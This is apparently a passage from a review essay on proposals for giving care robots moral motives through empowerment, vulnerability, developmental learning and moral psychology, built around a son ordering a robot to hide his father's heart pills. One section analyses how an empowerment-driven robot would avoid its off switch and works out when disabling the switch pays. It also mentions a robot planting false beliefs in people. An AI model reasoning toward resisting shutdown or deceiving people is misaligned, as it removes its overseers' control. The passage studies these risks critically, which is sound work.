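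Christov-Moore and colleagues think the risk of damage is worth taking because a system can't adapt much unless its surroundings can change it. Young children are highly sensitive to their environment, which exposes them to harm but also lets them learn. This example supports letting a robot learn from what happens to it. It is weaker support for making the robot's vision fail when it is low on energy, especially if its job is to help an old man out of the bath.

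A more basic difficulty is that a robot's mind can be separated from its body. If the manufacturer keeps a copy of the robot's policy and can load it into a new body, a fall down the stairs is not terminal in the paper's sense. To make the robot mortal, the company would have to give up its backups, and few customers would pay extra for that. Engineers could instead train the robot to treat damage to its present body as if it were final. That might work, but the robot's vulnerability would then depend partly on what its designers had taught it to value, and they could have taught it to value the old man directly.

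### Whether it would accept being switched off

A robot that is off can't influence anything, so its empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death and say that maximizing empowerment gives an agent "a natural drive for death aversion". Bostrom treated survival as a means to other goals, but this proposal makes it a goal from the start, so engineers can't remove the problem by choosing a harmless final goal.

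Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, describe a simulation that shows the problem. A robot shares a room with a person, and a safety system turns the robot off if it gets too close to them. The robot's empowerment is zero within that distance and reduced just outside it, because the person might step closer. A robot guided only by empowerment would therefore avoid the person, even though it hasn't learned to fear anyone and isn't penalized for being off.

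They report similar behaviour in a computer game, where the player could kill a companion character with an arrow. The companion was controlled by its own empowerment. Its model treated all the player's available actions as equally likely, including shooting it, so it avoided the line of fire and tended to keep away from him. When the researchers changed the model to rule out any player action that would kill the companion, it became less likely to flee.

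This "trust" assumption is sensible for a game but less reassuring for a robot with an off switch. The robot would be relaxed about people because it assumes that nobody will switch it off. If its owner sometimes does, a robot that learns from experience could learn that the assumption is false.

Man and Damasio respond differently to the worry about robots that protect themselves. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they want robots to have empathy as well, and propose two rules, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". Empathy might well stop a robot from injuring someone who reached for its off switch. But kind people generally still want to live, and an empathetic robot might decide that the family it serves would be better off if it kept running.

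Salge and Polani's main remedy is to have the robot maximize the person's empowerment as well as its own, along with the person's influence on what the robot senses, which should keep the robot nearby and responsive. They don't claim that this is a complete account of ethical behaviour. They also point out that an immediate shutdown can be dangerous, for instance if the robot is in the middle of a vital task.

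Adding the person's empowerment to the robot's objective helps, since an off switch gives the owner more options, but it may not help enough. Suppose the switch doubles the number of states the owner can bring about, which raises his empowerment by 1 bit, and being off would lower the robot's empowerment by 3 bits. The robot gives both equal weight and chooses whatever has the best average result. If it disables the switch, the owner loses 1 bit for certain, and the robot keeps 3 bits it would have lost if he had pressed it. The robot therefore does better by disabling the switch whenever it thinks the chance that he would press it is more than one in three. Different weights would change the threshold, but the robot would still have most reason to disable the switch when its owner is most likely to want to use it.

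The 2025 paper's remarks about sleep suggest a better reply. If the robot expects somebody to turn it on again, being off overnight isn't a terminal state, and the robot may even benefit if someone repairs it during that time. An agent that looks far enough ahead could accept this. It would have no such reason to accept being scrapped, and if a robot has started to hide people's medicine, its owner may well want to scrap it.

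### Care that depends on usefulness

The other main objection is that the proposal gives the robot a reason to look after people only while they are useful to it. Salge and Polani accept this about a robot driven by its own empowerment. Such a robot will probably be drawn towards a person who feeds or repairs it, and is likely to drift away over time from people who offer it no particular benefit.

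This leaves the old man in a bad position, since he has little to offer the robot. His son owns it, pays for its electricity and can send it back to the shop. A robot that wanted to preserve its future options would have good reason to please the son by moving the pills. Its vulnerability would add to the pressure, because a robot that needed nothing from the son would have less to fear from refusing him.

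Christov-Moore and colleagues define care as support for the wellbeing and survival of oneself and others that comes from intrinsic drives rather than external reward. Their argument from options shows that the robot may benefit from helping someone, as a farmer benefits from feeding a pig, but not that the robot would care in this sense. They could respond in two ways.

One part of the proposal is that a mortal agent can expand its "self" to include those who will outlive it. People sometimes think of their children or their country this way. But for a robot looking for something to carry on after it, the next model from the same factory would be a better candidate than an old man with a heart condition.

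Their other response is more promising. A robot needs a model of its own body, and it might reuse parts of that model to understand other embodied agents. What is good or bad for them could then partly overlap with what is good or bad for the robot. This would be affective empathy, and it wouldn't depend on whether the other agent was useful. It might not arise by itself, since a robot could use its own body to predict another's pain without caring about it. Engineers could also build the connection in, as Yoshida and Man have done in simulations that couple the needs of two agents.

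If engineers are going to build the connection anyway, they could leave the robot's survival out of it. In another of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't hurt the robot. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment does best by standing in the beam so that the person can get past. It has this incentive only if the person is near enough to use the gap. The robot gains nothing, and its body matters only because it can block the beam.

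More recent designs make human power the robot's main objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) predicts that such a robot would avoid overwhelming people with choices and would ask for confirmation when they might have made a mistake. In a minimal version of the model where people make errors 10% of the time, the robot asks twice before obeying. When deciding whether to give someone the means to harm themselves, it would weigh the power they would gain now against the power they might lose later.

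Comparing the options people would gain or lose could distinguish the two orders about the pills. A toddler who can reach the bottle gains one option now but may later lose all of them, so the robot should move it. The father would lose far more options without his medicine than his son would lose by being unable to punish him, so the robot should leave the medicine where it is. The robot can make both calculations without feeling fear, so if care means reliably protective behaviour, it may not require a vulnerable body.

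But a robot could protect people's options and still treat them badly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests, without a formal analysis, that its robot might give people false beliefs about each other's behaviour when true beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. For example, it might tell the father that his son had apologised when he hadn't. A man can also be miserable even if he has his pills, a working phone and an unlocked front door.

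A vulnerable robot might have an advantage here. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect machines that share human constraints to model human needs more accurately, and a robot that had been through something like pain or exhaustion might notice that the old man was suffering even when his options hadn't changed. But for the robot to be moved by his suffering, somebody would still have to build in or teach it some link between his condition and its own.

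## The proposal to teach robots moral emotions through interaction

Most children learn that hitting is wrong partly by hitting someone. The other child cries, a parent gets angry, and after this happens enough times, the hitting usually stops. Some researchers in developmental robotics think robots should learn morality in a similar way. According to *Physical AI* (2026), their field treats intelligence as a gradual learning process rather than a set of separately designed abilities.

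The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that engineers should build a program like a child's mind and then educate it. Pitti (2018) applies this to morality in *Ideas from Developmental Robotics and Embodied AI on the Questions of Ethics*. Because a robot meets every situation through its senses, he wants its ethics to develop "at the sensorimotor level", in the learned connections between what it senses and what it does. He thinks engineers should not write ethical rules into its memory. The robot's dependence on its senses is a good reason to think it needs experience to apply a rule such as "don't hurt people", since it has to recognize hurt when it sees it, but it is a weaker reason to leave the rule out.

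Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) present the most detailed design in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*. They also distrust rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. They object that a robot could follow this law only if it understood it fully, reasoned perfectly and saw the situation accurately. They want a robot that learns from other agents how to tell right from wrong by itself.

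In their main example, a robot watches one person hit another, who cries out. They think the robot should at least have a fitting emotion such as anger or compassion, work out who is responsible, and reproach the attacker or get in the way. They list seven competences it would need.

### From a body to social emotions

The first competence is a body whose condition matters to the robot, much as in the proposal to ground care in vulnerability. In this proposal, the robot also has simulated hormones that affect how it perceives and acts. A robot that registers a blow to its own arm as bad can compare that with the victim's cry.

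The second competence is development. The robot forms attachments to people, relies on them to help regulate its emotions, and gradually takes on their values. Robots with different upbringings should end up with different values. Balkenius and colleagues suggest showing such robots the same fight and comparing what they do.

The third is a set of social emotions, which they build from a simpler model that Rolls published in 1990. Hope is the expectation of something good and fear the expectation of something bad. Relief follows when the bad thing doesn't happen, and frustration when the good thing doesn't. An emotional state *E* is a list of four numbers, none of them negative:

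$$E = \langle e_{\text{hope}},\ e_{\text{fear}},\ e_{\text{relief}},\ e_{\text{frustration}} \rangle$$

Each emotion has its own number because an agent can hope for and fear the same event. The valence function *V* reduces the list to one number for how pleasant the state is:

$$V(E) = e_{\text{hope}} - e_{\text{fear}} + e_{\text{relief}} - e_{\text{frustration}}$$

(The printed paper lists frustration before relief, which would make frustration pleasant, but its text makes the intended signs clear.)

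The robot's reaction to an event then depends on the outcome minus the expectation:

$$V(E_{t+1}) = V(E_t) - V(E'_t)$$

Here *E′ₜ* is the emotional state the robot expected, *Eₜ* is the one that the outcome produced, and *Eₜ₊₁* is its reaction.

Suppose a robot brings the old man his tea. It has a hope of 0.8 that he will thank it and a fear of 0.1 that he will complain, so its expectation has a valence of 0.7. He barely looks up, which has a valence of 0.2, so the robot's reaction has a valence of 0.2 − 0.7, or −0.5. A frustration of 0.5 would fit, and so would a frustration of 0.6 mixed with a hope of 0.1, because the rule determines only the total valence. Balkenius and colleagues welcome this because it leaves room for individual differences. If the robot had instead dropped the cup and expected a scolding with a valence of −0.6, but nobody had said anything, it would react with a relief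 of 0 − (−0.6), or 0.6.

Shame and pride work like fear and hope. Shame is the expectation of social punishment, such as scorn, and pride is the expectation of praise or admiration. The rule also fits humiliation, which the proposal describes as more punishment than the agent expected. A robot that expects −0.3 and gets −0.9 has a reaction of −0.6. The proposal also says that too much praise can turn into embarrassment, but the rule gives the wrong sign in this case. A robot that expects 0.3 and gets 0.9 has a reaction of 0.6, which is pleasant.

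A bigger problem is that, on this definition, someone who expects no punishment has nothing to be ashamed of. A household robot is often alone with the old man, and shame won't restrain it then if it has learned that nobody finds out what happens.

### Learning from what happens to other people

The fourth competence, observational learning, gives the robot another source of restraint. The robot could detect the victim's distress from the pitch of a cry, a facial expression or a posture, without understanding language. It would then treat the distress as though its own action had caused it.

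Balkenius and colleagues suggest Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which *Q(s, a)* is the value the agent expects from taking action *a* in situation *s*. A simplified update, which ignores later rewards, is

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

where *r* is the reward and *α* is the speed of learning. Suppose hitting starts with a value of 0, *α* is 0.25, and the robot scores the victim's distress at −0.8. After it has watched one blow, the value of hitting falls to −0.2. After a second it is −0.35, and after a third about −0.46. A robot that picks the action with the highest value will now prefer doing nothing, which is still worth 0, and it has learned this without hitting anyone.

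This only works if the robot can match an action it sees to one it could perform. Balkenius and colleagues compare this ability to mirror neurons, brain cells found in monkeys that fire both when the animal acts and when it watches another do the same thing.

The robot can also learn about the people involved. It may give the attacker a negative value, since he will probably hit again, so that it doesn't have to judge every fight from scratch. How it should value the victim is less clear. It might raise her value to make up for the attack, or lower it because she is someone who gets hit. According to the proposal, both happen, in different situations.

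The fifth competence is seeing what caused what, so that the robot blames the right person. People do this from very little information. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched geometrical shapes move around a screen described them as angry, frightened or persistent. In a later experiment, participants watched animations of a fireball harming an object and chose which of two actions was more severe. A model based on physical factors such as force and distance predicted 80% of their choices. Engineers could build similar rules into a robot's vision, though the robot would need experience to tell a playful punch from a malicious one. Such rules would be less useful for the order to hide the father's heart pills, because a hand slowly lifting a bottle doesn't look violent.

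The sixth is learning what actions lead to. The robot stores pairs of actions and outcomes, so it can start from a desired outcome and search backwards for an action that produces it. Q-learning alone records how good an action was, but not what happened.

The seventh is understanding goals. The robot uses a generative model,

$$B = G(s, \varphi)$$

which produces behaviour *B* from the visible situation *s* and hidden parameters *φ*, including the agent's goal. The robot observes the behaviour and looks for the goal that would best explain it. If the victim keeps moving towards the door, she probably wants to leave, so opening it would help her and blocking it would hinder her. Even infants seem to prefer helpers to hinderers, according to a study the researchers cite.

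Under this proposal, a robot has empathy when it can use such a model to predict another agent's reaction and mirror that reaction in its own emotions. It shows compassion when it then searches for an action that will help.

The sixth competence is more important than the hitting example suggests, as the two orders about the pills show. When the robot moves the bottle away from the toddler, the child screams, which the robot scores at −0.8, and the parent is pleased, which it scores at 0.9. The total is 0.1, so the robot learns to do this again. When it puts the heart pills out of the father's reach, the father is upset and the son is pleased, and the scores are the same. A robot that learned only from these reactions could not tell the two orders apart, because they differ in their later consequences. The first may keep the toddler from swallowing the pills, while the second makes the father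 miss his dose.

Storing outcomes would help, but a robot that learned only from events would have to see a child poisoned before it knew that pills can harm children. People normally learn this by being told. The robot in the 2016 design has no language, which Balkenius and colleagues admit is a limitation. They also doubt that it could learn why raising a flag upside down might be a terrible thing to do. They take a more moderate position than Pitti, saying that with language the robot could learn norms faster and even use explicit moral rules, as long as it connected those rules to the seven competences.

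### Pain as the starting point

Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, begins with pain. Asada (2019), in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind*, proposes a working hypothesis with five steps:

1. Engineers give a robot a nervous system for pain.
2. The robot develops something like mirror neurons, and can feel pain in others.
3. It develops empathy, from simple emotional contagion up to compassion.
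4. A "proto-morality" emerges.
5. The robot becomes a moral agent, and people may owe it moral consideration in return.

For the second step, Asada draws on a computational model in which a young robot, like a baby, has poor vision and can't tell its own movements from other people's. It therefore links both to the same motor commands. Its vision later improves enough for it to tell them apart, but the early links remain, so seeing someone else move still activates its own motor system. He suggests that this mirroring could extend from movements to emotions.

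In people, one pain pathway carries information about where an injury is and how strong the pain is, and another makes it unpleasant. When volunteers in a brain-imaging study watched somebody they loved in pain, only the parts of the pain network linked to unpleasantness responded. Asada's robot would learn to relieve its own pain, for instance by rubbing the sore place. When it saw someone in a similar situation, it would recall its own experience and act to reduce their pain.

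It's doubtful whether the third step would lead to the fourth. A robot that finds a person's pain unpleasant has a reason to make the unpleasantness stop, but it could do that by leaving the room instead of helping. Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, a review of empathy in robots, raise a worse possibility. A robot with a drive to reduce its own pain might try to remove the sources of that pain, which could include the people who wanted its empathy. They also ask whether making robots that feel pain would be much like hurting them.

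Asada's own experiment covers little more than the first step of the hypothesis. His group made a soft touch sensor that registers a sharper rise in force from a hammer blow than from a rubbing finger. He writes that the moral behaviour is for now "a story of fantasy", and that researchers still have to connect the location of a pain with its unpleasantness, get the robot to recall the experience when someone else is hurt, and produce behaviour that helps.

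### Baby robots and foundation models

Many engineers now instead run robots on foundation models, which are large models trained on huge collections of data. In *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots*, Morasso (2026) argues that this will not produce a moral robot. He considers such models "intrinsically disembodied and ethically agnostic", however much information they have absorbed. He also thinks that neither selecting the training data for its ethics nor attaching a system of values to the finished model would be reliable enough for a robot that acts without supervision.

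He thinks people are sensitive to ethics because their thinking develops through having a body, being educated and dealing with others, and because they are aware of their own limits and eventual death. He therefore favours "baby robots" that start with a few basic abilities and learn from human companions. He suggests using the Always-On cognitive architecture, in which a robot perceives continuously and builds its own picture of its surroundings. He would eventually like to run it on neuromorphic chips, which process information more like a brain does, but nobody has yet done so.

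Morasso presents an argument but no experiment, and he holds the two approaches to different standards. He rejects foundation models partly because nobody can guarantee how they will behave, but nobody can guarantee the results of an education either. The man who wants to hide his father's pills has had a body, a childhood and plenty of human company, and he still wants to hide them. Morasso might reply that the man can at least see what is wrong with the order, but that claim needs evidence too, since a foundation model can also describe what is wrong with it.

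Morasso takes the idea of baby robots from an earlier paper he co-wrote, *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society* (Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso, 2025). That paper is mainly about how robots and people could work together, and it places ethics outside its focus. It also describes both approaches as decades from practical use. That already looks too pessimistic for robots run by large trained models, since Figure has tried a humanoid in 30 unfamiliar homes. Even if Morasso is right about which robots would be better, the ones run by large trained models may reach people's homes first.

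### What engineers have built

The 2016 design is an outline, and Balkenius and colleagues do not report a robot with all seven competences. They cite work on several parts of the design, including robots with simulated hormones, robots that form attachments, and software that recognizes facial expressions.

The closest attempts to give a robot a moral upbringing are quite modest. Lim and Yalçin describe a robot called Leonardo, which Cynthia Breazeal's group taught using the kind of speech adults use with infants. It learned to associate a Big Bird toy with good outcomes and a Cookie Monster toy with bad ones. This shows that a robot can learn to like or dislike something from a person's voice, but the robot wasn't making a moral judgment, because neither toy had helped or harmed anyone.

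Lim and Okuno built a more complete system in 2015. It had physical states, could mirror people, and included an artificial version of the insula, a brain region that may help turn states of the body into feelings. Human caregivers trained it with praise, prohibition, comfort and bids for attention. Lim and Yalçin call it a basic version and say that fuller emotional development would take far more learning.

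Other projects work on pain and empathy. In *Evolving robot empathy towards humans with motor disabilities through artificial pain generation*, a robot watches a person with an injured shoulder, maps the movement onto its own arm, and works out what kind of synthetic pain to generate. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) bases its model on human development, in which a person first has an emotion and then comes to share it with others, and applies the model to a task in which one agent can rescue another. Rescuing someone is closer to morality than only generating synthetic pain, but it is an easy case because nobody involved wants the victim to suffer.

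Researchers have continued to develop the methods in the past two years, often for other purposes. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), children taught a social robot in real time by judging its actions, as part of their own schoolwork. In *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots* (2026), a human tutor and a robot influence each other while the robot learns to move. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) models empathy directly, but only in simulation.

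Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026), in *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, added a caregiver to a baby simulator because earlier simulators usually modeled the baby alone. Their system replays real episodes of holding and soothing, and records what the baby would see and feel. It also distinguishes the caregiver's touch from the baby's own touch and from contact with objects. A robot that learned from being comforted would need this kind of data.

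### Learning from bad company

A robot that learns its values from people can learn bad ones. Balkenius and colleagues raise this objection themselves and ask how good we are as models. They cite a 1961 experiment by Bandura, Ross and Ross in which some children watched an adult attack a doll. When they later had a chance to play with the doll, these children were more likely to be aggressive towards it than children who had not seen the attack.

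The experiment shows that children copy what they see as well as learning from how it turns out. If the robot copies too, watching a beating teaches it both how to hit and that hitting is bad, and nothing in the design determines which lesson will be stronger. The experiment doesn't quite show that the learning rule fails, because the rule depends on the victim's distress and a doll has none.

A cruel household could also corrupt the learning rule. The son's approval can outweigh his father's distress, as the example of the pills showed. The robot may lower the value it assigns to the father because he is the one who always gets shouted at. It might even stop reacting to the shouting, if the update rule also governs how it responds to what it watches. If the son shouts at his father every evening, the robot comes to expect a scene worth −0.8, and its reaction to that scene becomes −0.8 −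 (−0.8), or 0. It may still have learned not to shout, but it no longer has the emotion that would make it step in.

Balkenius and colleagues accept that the robot's morality will depend on "where it spends its formative years". They say it will still be moral, in the sense that it acts consistently with its own appraisals of situations. By that definition, a robot raised by the son could hide the pills and still count as moral. This is hard to reconcile with their hope that such robots will deserve the public's full trust.

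A designer has some options that parents lack. Lim and Yalçin point out that robots can build on each other's learning, for example by starting from a saved copy. A company could raise one robot among carefully chosen people, test it with staged fights and orders about pills, and then copy it into every machine it sells. All the machines would benefit from one good upbringing, but they would also share any fault the tests missed. The company would also have to decide whether the robots should keep learning after the sale. If they did, the son could still corrupt his robot, but otherwise the robots could not adapt to the people they lived with, which is one of the main reasons for teaching them this way.

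The designer could also fix some values in advance, for example by making distress count double. Hiding the father's pills would then score −1.6 + 0.9, or −0.7, and the robot would learn not to do it. But moving the pills away from the toddler would also score −0.7. To get both cases right, the robot has to weigh later harm as well as immediate distress, and the designer has to stop the son from training this out of it. Pitti would probably object that this is a coded rule. The 2016 design could accommodate it more easily because its robot already starts with some built-in values.

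Pitti also favours learning algorithms that keep an explicit hypothesis about the situation and revise it when a prediction fails, because the robot can then explain that hypothesis to its user. This might help if the explanations also reached someone other than the son, because that person could discover that the robot had come to regard the father as deserving punishment, and correct it. Pitti admits that a robot that learns by testing hypotheses must be free to act and sometimes to fail, which is a serious drawback when the mistake involves heart medicine.

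## The proposal to design robots from the findings of moral psychology

A robot that learns morals from its owner could learn bad ones if, for example, he shouts at his father every evening. To reduce that risk, an engineer could start from the way adults make moral judgements, which psychologists have studied for decades, and build the same structure into the machine. On this view, the parts of the robot's moral judgement should serve the same functions as the corresponding parts in people, but it doesn't matter much what its body feels, or whether it feels anything.

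### Fast intuitions, slow reasons and trust

*Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots* (Kuipers, 2016) begins with the standard advice that a rational agent should maximize its expected utility, which usually means its own reward. If everyone does this, everyone can end up worse off, as when herders keep adding animals to a shared pasture until the grass is gone. Kuipers thinks morality is a set of constraints that help people avoid such results. Driving on the right is a simple example, since each driver gives up a little freedom and everyone's journey is safer and quicker.

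His design follows Haidt's social intuitionist model, in which a situation triggers a quick intuition that determines the person's judgement. Reasoning comes later, mostly to justify the judgement to other people. People rarely change their own minds by reasoning, but they can change one another's intuitions through examples and arguments.

In the robot, the quick intuitions are rules based on Haidt's six foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty). Each rule contains a pattern and fires when the situation matches it. The pattern for harm has an agent and a "patient", who goes from happy or satisfied to sad or needy. If the robot saw an older boy take a younger boy's lunch money, it would identify the older boy as the agent and the younger boy as the patient, and the rule would fire. The closeness of the match can then serve as a reward in reinforcement learning,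 so that the robot learns what to do in such situations. A slower process explains and justifies the reaction. The robot and the people around it also influence each other's judgements, more slowly still.

Kuipers also wants the robot to show people that they can trust it. He discusses a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy man who came in for a colonoscopy and transplanting his organs. Almost everyone says the surgeon shouldn't. Kuipers conjectures that people object because, once the news got out, patients would avoid colonoscopies and more of them would die of cancer. A robot's choices also show people how it makes decisions. He thinks a self-driving car should slow down in a narrow street before any child runs out, partly so that people can see it is being careful. Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* adds that exact copies of a robot might share one reputation, so one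 robot could earn or lose trust for all of them.

Kuipers has outlined the robot but not built it. In 2016 he judged that computer vision could not yet recognize the moral content of a scene. The vision-language models in today's humanoids make this less of an obstacle, but he also wanted the robot to work out people's intentions, choose a sensible way to frame a problem, and discuss its reasons with others.

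A designer might not want to copy every part of this structure. If Haidt is right, human moral reasoning is often a search for excuses, and a robot that reasoned the same way would act first and then produce a persuasive defence of whatever it had done. Its owner would learn little from the defence about why the robot acted, and might find it harder to identify a bad rule.

### Norms, words and explanations

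The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz give the robot's explanations a larger role. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), they list four capacities that make people morally competent and ask how an engineer could give each one to a machine. They later rearrange the list into five components in *Learning How to Behave*: a robot needs moral norms and a moral vocabulary, and it uses them in moral judgement, action and communication.

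Most of the design depends on norms. A norm requires, forbids or permits an action, and it usually applies only in certain settings. When researchers asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they gave were specific to the scene. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) therefore proposes that a robot store norms in a structured form, activate the ones that fit the context, and keep updating them. A robot in a sickroom, for example, would recognize the setting and use the norms for it to judge other people's actions and choose its own.

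Several norms can apply at once. In an interview with Brown University (2014), Malle asks what a medical robot should do if a cancer patient begs for more morphine and the supervising doctor can't be reached. The robot presumably has a norm to relieve pain and another against exceeding the doctor's orders. Malle and Scheutz describe norms as graded, so the robot could compare the strengths of the two, but somebody would have to find out what those strengths are in that situation. Whatever it did, it could use its moral vocabulary to justify the choice, apologize, or say it would do better next time.

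Malle, Rosen and colleagues think nobody could program the whole network of human norms in advance, so the robot has to learn them. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, they propose to study which norms people hold, build a system that can learn them, and then test the robot repeatedly using feedback from the community. This gives researchers more control than raising the robot in one household would, because they can choose whose norms it learns and who checks the results.

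Much of the proposal was still a plan when Malle, Bello and Scheutz wrote about it. Their paper *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* says that there was no solid cognitive or computational model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. Malle and Scheutz also judged that the robots of the time had "at best rudimentary moral competence".

### Intuitions about agents, deeds and consequences

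Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, focus on an earlier step, deciding what values an AI system should have. If a committee of experts decides, it may overlook what other people value, and those people may refuse to use the system. If designers follow the majority's preferences, they may build in its prejudices. Cecchini and colleagues want to use moral intuitions instead, meaning moral judgements that people make quickly, effortlessly and confidently, such as that torturing a cat for fun is wrong.

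Researchers would collect these intuitions in experiments designed to reduce bias. For example, telling participants that a question is controversial can make them less overconfident. The researchers would then look for principles and arguments that support the intuitions. Some conflicts would remain. Cecchini and colleagues call a conflict reasonable if each side favours a different form of cooperation, can give compelling reasons, and holds a view that is not the product of bias. They leave reasonable conflicts to politics.

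The proposal would produce a short list of well-supported values, or several competing lists, but not a procedure that a robot could run. It leaves that procedure to future work and suggests only that engineers might imitate the emotions and mental shortcuts behind human intuitions.

The proposal uses the Agent, Deed and Consequence (ADC) model, among other theories, to explain why intuitions conflict. According to this model, people consider an agent's character and intentions, the action itself, and its consequences. In an example from Nanowerk (2022), a patient is making obnoxious demands, and a nurse lies to that patient so that she can treat someone in more urgent need. Most people think lying is bad but would accept this lie.

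Dubljević had already worked with other researchers to turn the ADC model into a formula and a set of decision trees for AI programs, as his university, NC State, describes. The formula is

$$M = W_A A + W_D D + W_C C$$

where *A*, *D* and *C* are ratings of the agent, deed and consequence from 1 to 5. The weights add up to 1, and a programmer or user sets them. *M* is the moral value of the option.

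The researchers illustrate the proposal with a robot in a collapsed building. The robot has reached two victims, and one of them orders it to carry them both out. If it obeys, two other people die further inside. If it keeps searching, it saves all four. The researchers rate obedience 5 for agent, 4 for deed and 3 for consequence, and disobedience 4, 4 and 5. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, obedience scores 3.9 and disobedience 4.4, so the robot should keep searching. The researchers say that these ratings are arbitrary examples. The ratings also depend on knowing the outcomes, whereas a real robot would have to estimate its chance of finding anybody before the building collapsed further.

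Dubljević is also part of a team that works with Sava, a humanoid robot intended for people with mild cognitive impairment. Respess, Blalock and Lobaton report in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* on a pilot study with 11 older adults and 9 family carers, nearly all of whom thought such a robot could help with loneliness. The study was about conversation and emotional support, but the team proposes the ADC model as a way for future care robots to handle harder decisions, including when to dispense medicine that a patient hasn't asked for.

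### Virtue instead of value alignment

A formula like this gives a number for any set of ratings, including a sadist's. Wallach and Vallor (2020), in *Moral machines*, make a similar complaint about value alignment in general. Researchers in that field prefer to talk about utility functions, goals and preferences, which are easy to use in a computer but have no ethical significance of their own. A utility function could rank cruelty above kindness. Wallach and Vallor argue that nobody can be sure an AI at least as capable as a person will be safe and do good unless it embodies something like virtue. They think virtue is a better long-term goal for safety research than value alignment.

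Here, to "embody" a virtue such as honesty or kindness means to have a lasting disposition to notice certain things and respond to them well. The word has little to do with having a physical body, since the argument also covers AI that isn't a robot. An engineer who took this approach would try to give the machine such dispositions, and would not treat a high score as what makes an action good.

The proposal is about what to aim for, so it includes no formula for choosing an action and no robot to test. Aristotle placed courage between recklessness and cowardice, but in practice an engineer still has to find the right point between them. A robot that was both kind and honest could also still have to choose between kindness and honesty.

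### A patient who refuses his medicine

Suppose instead that the old man refuses to take his heart pills because they make him dizzy, and asks his care robot not to tell the family. His son owns the robot, and his daughter comes every day to look after him.

Haidt's foundations give the robot conflicting reasons. Care is mostly a reason to tell the family, because the old man could die without the pills, though he could also fall if they make him dizzy. Fairness gives the daughter some claim to know, since she does most of the work and would have to deal with the results of a stroke. Loyalty is a reason to keep the secret or to reveal it, depending on whether the robot owes it to the old man or to his family. The robot might defer to the authority of the doctor who prescribed the pills, the son who paid for the robot, or the old man himself as the father. Liberty is a reason to let him decide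 for himself.

Kuipers's robot would start with its fast rules, which might well mislead it. On the first day without the pills, the old man stops feeling dizzy and goes from needy to satisfied, which looks like care. The harm may come weeks later, and it's unclear whether the agent of that harm should be the man who refused the pills or the robot that kept quiet. Betrayal is much easier to recognize, because he would be upset as soon as he found out that the robot had told his daughter. So the robot needs to predict the harm and have a rule about who is responsible for an omission.

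The robot also needs a way to combine the foundations, which Kuipers doesn't provide. Suppose that telling the family scores 0.6 for care, 0.3 for fairness, 0.4 for authority, −0.7 for loyalty and −0.5 for liberty. The total is 0.1, so the robot tells the family. If loyalty counted one and a half times as much, the total would be −0.25 and the robot would keep the secret.

Considering trust doesn't settle the matter either, because a care robot would have to determine whether the patient's trust or the family's matters more. Patients might hide pills under their tongues and tell the robot nothing if it were known to report secrets, but families might send back a robot known to keep them.

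The ADC formula combines its parts, so it gives a definite answer once someone supplies the ratings and weights. The ratings below are invented. The two sets of weights, listed in the order agent, deed and consequence, are ones the researchers used for the collapsed building.

| Option | A | D | C | Score with 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | Score with 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the secret | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
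| Tell the family | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Ask why he refuses and offer to call the doctor with him | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Hide a pill in his food | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

Between the first two options, the robot would keep the secret with one set of weights and reveal it with the other. Calling the doctor is better than either, and the doctor might be able to prescribe something that doesn't make the old man dizzy. But the formula only evaluates options, so another part of the robot would have to generate this one. And if he refused to discuss it, a robot with the second set of weights would put the pill in his soup.

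Respess and colleagues propose expressing the model's judgements in deontic logic, which uses operators for what is obligatory, permissible or prohibited. A designer could use the logic to prohibit secret medication whatever the score. That would help, but the ADC model doesn't determine which actions deserve an absolute ban. A ban on all deception would stop the robot from hiding the pill, but it would also prohibit the nurse's lie.

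*Machine Ethics in Care* discusses the suggestion that a care robot should be a "moral avatar" of its user, to support the user's autonomy. This could settle which weights the robot should use, because it would adopt the old man's. It would probably keep his secret, at least if he understood the risk. But the designer would have to be sure who the user was, because a moral avatar of the son might have hidden the pills.

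### Interests that people do not state

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks alignment research pays too much attention to what people say they want and what their choices reveal. The body regulates temperature, blood sugar and blood pressure without the person noticing. Miller says these processes have goals, in the sense that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a house warm, and argues that human values should include those goals. He imagines a woman training for a jujitsu competition who tells her sparring robot to attack as hard as it can. She doesn't mean it literally, and the robot needs to know how much pressure her elbow can take, although she couldn't say exactly. A teenager with anorexia may insist that she shouldn't eat even though she is close to heart failure.

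His point applies to the old man who refuses his pills. The man doesn't mention what his heart needs, so a robot that considered only his words would miss it. His dizziness might be a sign that the pills are lowering his blood pressure too far. If the robot measured his blood pressure, it might find that he and his doctor were both partly right.

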